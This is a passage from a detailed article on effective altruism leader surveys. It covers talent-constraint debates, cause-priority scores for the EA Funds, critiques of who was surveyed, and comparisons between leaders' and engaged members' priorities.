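Higher pay might not help much either. Suppose ten people each earn $50,000 and their employer has to offer 10% more to attract an eleventh. If everyone gets the raise, the new recruit adds $105,000 to the wage bill, of which $50,000 goes to existing staff. One respondent in 2017 guessed that raising salaries by half would increase hiring by only about 10%. 80,000 Hours still thought that organisations short of a particular kind of worker should seriously consider paying more.

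The article gave another definition, which 80,000 Hours and other organisations sometimes used. Under it, an organisation is talent constrained if someone who could get a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more by taking it than by earning to give. This compares the person's contribution in the job with what they could donate, rather than with their salary. 80,000 Hours noted in a footnote that, oddly, this makes an organisation looking for a community organiser more constrained than one with an equally valuable vacancy for a chief operating officer, because community organisers earn less elsewhere.

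80,000 Hours kept much of its original advice. It still believed that from 2014 onwards large new funders, above all Open Philanthropy, had created more demand for certain skills than there were people to meet it. It advised anyone who might fit a role needing these skills to try for one first, and thought earning to give was rarely the best choice for them. Others could still do a lot of good by donating or building up skills. It told everyone to test their fit without committing much and to keep a back-up plan, adding "probably don't quit your job or bet the farm".

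In April 2019, 80,000 Hours added a notice to its 2015 article and to the pages on the 2017 and 2018 surveys. It wrote that the term "talent gaps" had caused confusion, and that the pages might mislead people who did not also read the clarifications. In August 2021, it added a second notice to the 2015 article, with a link to an update on how the balance between funding and people had changed over the previous five years.

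### The 2024 survey

In 2024, 25 attendees of the forum's successor answered these questions again, as reported in *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* (Moss and Sleegers, 2025). The organisers had chosen them with a particular focus on EA's branding and funding. A shorter version sent to about 100 other organisations received only seven replies. Respondents rated every skill from 1 to 7 instead of choosing six, so adding an option no longer took votes from the others. Leadership and strategy was rated highest, at 6.8. Management, government and policy expertise, and media skills were also rated highly, while philosophical training came last at 3.0, as philosophers had in 2017 and 2018.

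Attendees also said that their organisations could make good use of another $86 million over the next year, so they were hardly short of people alone. To value new staff, the survey replaced the old question about losing a recent hire for three years with three others. Respondents gave the compensation that would make up for each of the following:

| Loss | Junior, mean | Senior, mean |
|---|---|---|
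| Hiring the second choice instead of the first | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Leaving the post empty | $272,222 | $1.45m |
| The EA community not gaining someone with the lifetime impact of a typical hire | $2.04m | $7.31m |

This wording separates the value of a particular applicant from the value of filling the post, which the earlier surveys had not distinguished. The answers also support Lewis's account of junior jobs. The median value of hiring the second choice for a junior post, rather than nobody, was $95,000. Moss and Sleegers thought this might be no more than the cost of employing the person, in which case hiring them would often not be worthwhile. An organisation could therefore value its first choice highly and still have good reason to turn away its second choice.

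The new figures are no more reliable than the old ones. Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and two of them, Jessica McCurdy and Patrick Gruban, said they had felt rushed. Gruban was especially wary of the monetary values and would have preferred a working group to discuss them. Moss replied that different wordings had produced very high values year after year. He suspected that if the values were misleading, it was more because respondents gave the answers that looked best than because they were confused.

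### The dispute of February 2026

Nick (2026) made the old complaint again in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*. Every post on the 80,000 Hours job board seemed to attract hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials. Nick asked why, if the problems were so urgent and the organisations had money, they did not create more jobs.

Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, gave two reasons. Applicants with great credentials often lacked the skills or knowledge of EA or AI safety that a job required, and organisations could not easily manage more people. He added that there were many valuable jobs outside EA organisations. 80,000 Hours had said nearly all of this in 2018.

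Nick answered that employers with 300 good applicants can always be choosy, and that technology companies had hired and trained imperfect candidates during the pandemic because they really needed them. Nick added that if management was the limit, funders should pay for more managers and more training. Ebenezer Dukakis, another forum user, compared 80,000 Hours to a restaurant that advertises its jackfruit tacos all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. The tacos may be as good as advertised, Dukakis argued, but people who crossed town and got none will not come back. Dukakis wanted the restaurant to keep advertising but to say how many tacos it had.

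Alex Parry questioned whether experienced managers were as rare as employers believed. Parry had concluded from conversations with mid-career people that EA organisations gave too much weight to experience within the movement, so that someone with two years in an EA job could beat a candidate who had held far more responsibility elsewhere. If so, the organisations were causing part of the shortage by rejecting people who could have managed the junior staff they could not take on.

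## Which causes the respondents favoured, and whom they represented

In 2017 and 2018, 80,000 Hours asked respondents about causes in terms of donations to the four EA Funds. In 2018, respondents estimated how much money each of the other three funds would need to do as much good as $1,000 given to the EA Community Fund. 80,000 Hours converted the answers into scores, with the EA Community Fund fixed at 100. The median score was 5 for the global development fund, which means it would take $20,000 to match the $1,000, and 167 for the long-term future fund, which means it would take about $600.

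| Fund | Median score, 2017 | Median score, 2018 | 10th to 90th percentile, 2018 | Votes for most cost-effective, 2017 | Votes for most cost-effective, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future | 100 | 167 | 16–283 | 11.75 | 18 |
| EA Community | 100 | 100 | – | 6.75 | 7 |
| Animal Welfare | 10 | 10 | 3–107 | 1.75 | 2 |
| Global Development | 5 | 5 | 1–63 | 2.75 | 1 |

The Long-Term Future Fund won about half of the 23 votes in 2017 and nearly two-thirds of the 28 votes in 2018. When a respondent rated several funds equally, 80,000 Hours split the vote among them, so some votes are fractions.

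Respondents agreed much less about the size of the differences. In 2017 the 90th-percentile answer was 3,000 times the 10th-percentile answer, according to 80,000 Hours, and individual answers varied over five orders of magnitude. In 2018 the 90th-percentile score for global development was 63 times the 10th-percentile score.

The wider movement gave global poverty a higher priority than the leaders did. In the 2017 EA Survey, 41% of the 1,450 people named poverty reduction as their top priority, while the Global Development Fund received 12% of the leaders' votes that year and 4% the next. 80,000 Hours nevertheless told donors who broadly accepted EA's outlook to adjust their views "quite a bit" towards those of the leaders. It thought the group included many of the best-informed people in the movement, and noted that most of them had focused on global development or animal welfare before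 changing their minds.

Nick Beckstead managed both the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Community Fund, so the scores partly measured confidence in him as well as support for the causes. 80,000 Hours pointed out that he also had less money from other sources for his areas than the other managers had for theirs, which could make each extra donation to him more valuable. One respondent in 2018 suggested a similar fund under someone with more time than Beckstead, and thought $600 given to it would do as much good as $1,000 given to the EA Community Fund.

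The question was also about the next donation rather than how much a cause should receive in total, so someone could want global health to keep the largest share of the movement's money and still think the next $1,000 would do more good elsewhere. It did not cover careers, although three-quarters of the 2018 respondents thought their answers were a decent guide to the value of people going to work in the four areas.

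### Reese's count

After 80,000 Hours announced the 2017 results on the EA Forum, Jacy Reese commented there that the makeup of the respondents was a problem. Reese had taken the survey and worked at an organisation concerned with both animals and the far future. He sorted the respondents by employer and counted 14 in meta work, 12.5 in work on the far future, 3 in poverty and 1.5 in animal welfare. He guessed that the five people without an affiliation were similar. He wrote that readers should not be surprised that such a group preferred meta work and the far future.

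The count depends on some debatable labels. Reese put Open Philanthropy's five respondents under meta work, although the foundation also made large grants for global health and farm animals. But under any labelling, few respondents would count as working mainly on poverty.

Reese thought that the Against Malaria Foundation and The Humane League, an animal charity, belonged in EA as much as some of the far-future groups on the list. He argued that choosing organisations by their founders' ties to EA favoured far-future work, a newer field, and conveniently matched 80,000 Hours' own priorities.

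Reese was also worried about groupthink, and the results had made him more worried that it explained his own belief in the importance of the far future. People in EA put great weight on what its leaders believe, so one person's opinion can spread through the group and look like a consensus. Suppose two leaders favour the far future only because of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's calculation of how many beings could one day exist. A survey would count that one argument as two votes. Reese suggested asking leaders to rate the arguments directly.

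Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours replied that the article listed the organisations near the top, so readers could judge the sample. He thought the main flaw was that GiveWell was barely represented, as its staff had supplied one vote and no numbers because they had no clear view. Specialists in a single cause had been more likely to skip the question, which could also bias the result. Wiblin, like Reese, gave more weight to people whose job was to compare causes at organisations not committed to any one of them. The sample included nine global priorities researchers, who had given the poverty and animal funds a total of half a vote.

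Wiblin agreed that people should be careful about all choosing the same causes. But he thought anyone surprised by the votes had a reason to move their own view towards the leaders', even if they did not yet act on it. Reese's point about shared arguments limits how far they should move, because nine researchers who have read the same papers and talked to each other provide less evidence than nine who formed their opinions independently.

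### The checks of 2018

A year later 80,000 Hours examined the problem more thoroughly. It classified the 2018 respondents by what they worked on: 10 on the long-term future, 8 on meta research, 7 on movement building, 4 on animal welfare, 2 on poverty and 5 on other things. It noted that this imbalance need not be a sign of bias, since people who become convinced that a cause is important tend to work on it.

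80,000 Hours then repeated the analysis with one vote for each organisation, divided among its respondents. The conclusions hardly changed, so they did not depend on a few large employers such as Open Philanthropy. But reweighting could not account for organisations missing from the list. Only two of the 20 named organisations, GiveWell and Charity Science: Health, worked mainly on global poverty.

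To deal with that, 80,000 Hours wrote to 20 people at GiveWell and at charities that GiveWell or Animal Charity Evaluators had recommended. All had thought of themselves primarily as effective altruists before taking their jobs. If they preferred their own causes, that would only confirm that people in the movement disagreed and that the choice of respondents mattered. If even they rated the long-term future as highly as their own work, that would suggest broad agreement. Thirteen replied. Eleven of them, six from animal welfare and five from global poverty, rated all four funds.

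| Fund | Original sample, median | Poverty and animal staff, median | Combined, median | Combined, 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Community | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| Long-Term Future | 167 | 100 | 100 | 17–275 |
| Animal Welfare | 10 | 133 | 23 | 4–230 |
| Global Development | 5 | 33 | 10 | 1–98 |

The new group was split. About half of its votes went to the two funds for animals and poverty, and half to the two that the leaders preferred. In the original sample, by contrast, nobody who worked on movement building or the long-term future thought that direct work on poverty or animals was as cost-effective. Adding the eleven people to the original sample doubled the score for global development and more than doubled that for animal welfare, but left both far behind. The Long-Term Future Fund lost its lead over the EA Community Fund. (80,000 Hours gave the original sample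 as 27 and the combined one as 39, which is one too many. The 28 votes in the original sample suggest that 27 was the mistake.)

This is fair evidence that leaving out poverty and animal charities did not create the leaders' preference for the long-term future. It is weaker evidence of how strong that preference was, because the combined medians depend on how many people 80,000 Hours chose to add from each field, and the original respondents still outnumbered the newcomers by more than two to one.

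The new respondents had also belonged to EA before taking their jobs, so they had met the same arguments as the leaders and felt some of the same social pressures. The check therefore could not show whether the leaders held their view for good reasons. 80,000 Hours suggested several bad reasons. Leaders might enjoy arguments that make the movement seem controversial or cutting-edge, or prefer causes with compelling abstract arguments to causes that are easier to solve. They might follow intellectual fashion, neglect popular forms of charity to show their sophistication, or hire people who agree with them. A more flattering explanation was that full-time staff had spent longer with the arguments, while press coverage of EA had mostly attracted people who already cared about poverty. The survey gave no way to tell which of these explanations was right.

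### Dividing the movement's resources

In 2019, respondents said roughly what percentage of EA's resources should go to each cause over the next five years. These resources included some of Open Philanthropy's money, donations from other large donors, and the work and influence of the thousand or so most engaged people. Aaron Gertler published the results for CEA in *EA Leaders Forum* (2019). On average, respondents allocated 54.3% to the long-term future, 23.5% to near-term causes (global health, and farmed and wild animals) and 20.3% to meta work. AI received about 30%, more than all the near-term causes together. Nearly everyone allocated something to each of the three groups.

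Respondents were quite unsure of their answers. They also estimated the chance that some neglected cause deserved over 20% of the movement's resources, and the median of 25 answers was 36.5%. Such a cause would have ranked above every option on the list, since CEA had split AI into separate options for shorter and longer timelines, and neither averaged 20%.

Although the average for AI was 30%, some respondents feared that the movement had already gone too far with it. When asked what EA might regret in five years, one named overfunding AI work and another named a big bet on AI that turned out to be "a damp squib". A third complained that AI had too much money while many people who wanted to help could find no way to contribute. This person also thought the community was too centralised, which led to groupthink. Others also mentioned groupthink or centralised thinking.

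Gertler advised against putting much weight on the averages, because most people had probably answered very quickly. He thought they were mainly useful for ruling out extremes, such as a median of zero for wild animals. One reader noted that the 3.5% average for wild animals implied about 35 of the thousand most engaged people working on the cause, while the main organisation in the field had eight employees, most of them part-time. CEA had not estimated how the movement was dividing its resources at the time, so respondents had no common starting point.

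In 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), Benjamin Todd compared estimated spending and work in 2019 with what attendees of the 2020 forum considered ideal. The 2020 forum had more staff from organisations focused on the long-term future, but Todd found the answers very similar to those of 2019.

| Cause | Ideal share, 2020 forum | Estimated actual share, 2019 |
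|---|---|---|
| AI | 28% | 13% |
| Meta work | 23% | 17% |
| Global poverty | 9% | 30% |
| Biosecurity | 9% | 8% |
| Broad work on the long-term future, such as better institutions | 9% | 1% |
| Animal welfare | 8% | 12% |

The actual shares are very rough. To add money and labour together, Todd valued a year of work at $100,000, which he said could easily be off by a factor of ten. The gap for global poverty came almost entirely from money, because global health received 44% of funding but only 6% of the most engaged members worked on it. Many of GiveWell's donors would not have funded other causes. Todd hoped to reach the leaders' proportions by expanding the other areas, not by cutting global health. He also based career advice on the comparison, telling people torn between global health and an area with too few resources to choose the latter by default.

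### The guest list

The 2019 results restarted the argument about who counted as a leader. Readers asked why DeepMind was on the list of respondents' employers when the Against Malaria Foundation and GiveDirectly were not. Someone from Rethink Charity wrote that CEA had invited the organisation and its associated projects, including Rethink Priorities, in earlier years but not that year.

One commenter argued that the list looked like a subset of the movement made up of organisations concerned with the long-term future, especially AI, and based in a few cities. By the commenter's count, about half the respondents were in London (apparently including Oxford) and about 30% in the San Francisco Bay Area. The commenter named seven organisations that one would expect at a meeting on the movement's direction, among them GiveWell, Charity Entrepreneurship and Founders Pledge. The commenter wrote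 that an average of 30% for AI means something quite different if the people who favour other causes are missing, and also saw some irony in polling so narrow a group when the respondents themselves wanted EA to be more open to different views.

Gertler replied that CEA had looked for people who shaped the movement as a whole, not representatives of each cause. He doubted that the head of the Against Malaria Foundation would get much out of most sessions. Employees of single-cause organisations on the list often had experience in movement-building or other causes. CEA had invited people from three of the seven organisations, but they had either not come or not answered the survey. Gertler would not say which three, because one organisation had asked CEA not to disclose whether it had taken part. He agreed that the event "did skew longtermist", meaning towards the view that improving the long-term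 future is a leading moral priority.

Max Dalton, CEA's interim director at the time of the forum and its executive director by the time he commented, explained how the invitees were chosen. Amy Labenz, who ran the event, drew up a long list of possible invitees with suggestions from outside advisers. Labenz, Julia Wise and Dalton then voted yes, no or maybe on each name, and Labenz made the final choice. Dalton conceded that their personal networks and assumptions had probably biased the list.

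Dalton thought that the name "EA Leaders Forum" was probably a mistake, and so was the way CEA had framed the results. The post reported the opinions of people whom CEA's staff had found it useful to bring together, but it suggested that EA's leaders had identified the right priorities and that readers should probably adopt them. He thought the results should change readers' minds less than this framing implied. He also said that CEA had a history of promoting longtermism "in somewhat underhand ways", so readers were right to be suspicious. His example was a handbook he had published as an introduction to EA. He had not consulted enough people outside longtermism, and the handbook gave too much space to AI safety.

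Dalton wanted CEA to become more neutral between causes. One idea was to pay an independent contractor to find and survey people who had spent at least two years comparing causes full-time. CEA would no longer have chosen the respondents, but this might not have changed the answers much. The nine global priorities researchers surveyed in 2017 had favoured the long-term future even more strongly than the rest of the sample, and such researchers often work for organisations whose influence the critics disliked.

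### Leaders and the most engaged members

Todd (2020), in *New data suggests the 'leaders'' priorities represent the core of the community*, argued that critics had wrongly compared the leaders with respondents to the open EA Survey, who included people with little connection to the movement. The 2019 survey also asked respondents to rate their engagement from 1 to 5. About 450 of 2,100 chose 5, which meant they were heavily involved, for example through a job at an EA organisation. Allowing for those who had not answered, Todd estimated that the movement had around 1,000 such members.

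Of this group, 48% chose a longtermist cause as their top priority, 28% meta work and 24% a near-term cause. The leaders had on average allocated 54%, 20% and 24% to these. Including people at level 4 lowered the longtermist share to 43% and raised the near-term share to 33%. At level 3, the most popular causes were global poverty (30%) and climate change (20%). Todd concluded that the real divide was between the core of the movement and its newer or less involved members. He thought it reasonable to design events such as EA Global, the movement's main conference series, around the core's priorities.

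The two surveys measured different things, as Todd acknowledged, so similar percentages in them need not reflect similar opinions. If everyone in a group would give 60% of resources to AI and 40% to global health, AI is the top cause of 100% of its members, but its ideal share is only 60%.

Engagement was also difficult to define. People who don't share an EA organisation's priorities find it harder to get a job there, so a scale that counts such jobs as engagement will tend to place longtermists at the top. Todd tried to avoid this by looking at users of the EA Forum, and again found a similar pattern. Denise Melchin objected that people who were not longtermists might rate themselves as less engaged, or stop identifying with EA, without changing their donations or career plans. Michael Plant, another commenter, feared that the core had come to resemble the leaders because dissenters had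 left. He added that if leaders ought to represent the community, they should not celebrate having changed its priorities, and CEA could simply invite a wider range of people.

Jonas Vollmer knew many more people who had converted to longtermism than people who had left because of it. Melchin wondered how many of these converts would describe themselves that way. Melchin was agnostic about longtermism but had put the community's preferences first, and suspected that others felt they had to appear longtermist to keep their access to the community. David Moss, who worked on the EA Survey, had data showing that many members had switched to longtermist causes. But comparable figures went back only to 2017, so he could not rule out that others had left before then. Todd accepted that people might be leaving, but thought the problem would then be that the core's unusual priorities were driving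 people away, not that leaders failed to represent the core.

A later survey, which asked a question more like the leaders' own, weakens Todd's case. In the winter of 2023–24, the organisers of the EA Survey asked roughly 600 people how they would divide resources among causes. On average they gave 29.7% to global health and development, 23.2% to AI, 16.0% to other existential risks, 18.7% to farmed animals and 5.1% to wild animals. Excluding other causes and meta work (which was not an option), they gave about 42% to the long-term future, compared with 70% for the leaders of 2019. Highly engaged people gave somewhat more to AI and farmed animals, but global health still came first. Opinions may have changed in the four years between the surveys, and the leaders' list of causes was longer. Still, the difference is far larger than the one Todd found, which suggests that his comparison of top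 causes with ideal shares made the two groups look more alike than they were.

CEA has since moved in the direction Dalton proposed. According to a summary by the online reference site Longterm Wiki, its strategy for 2025–26 is to build the community around EA's principles instead of aligning itself with particular causes.
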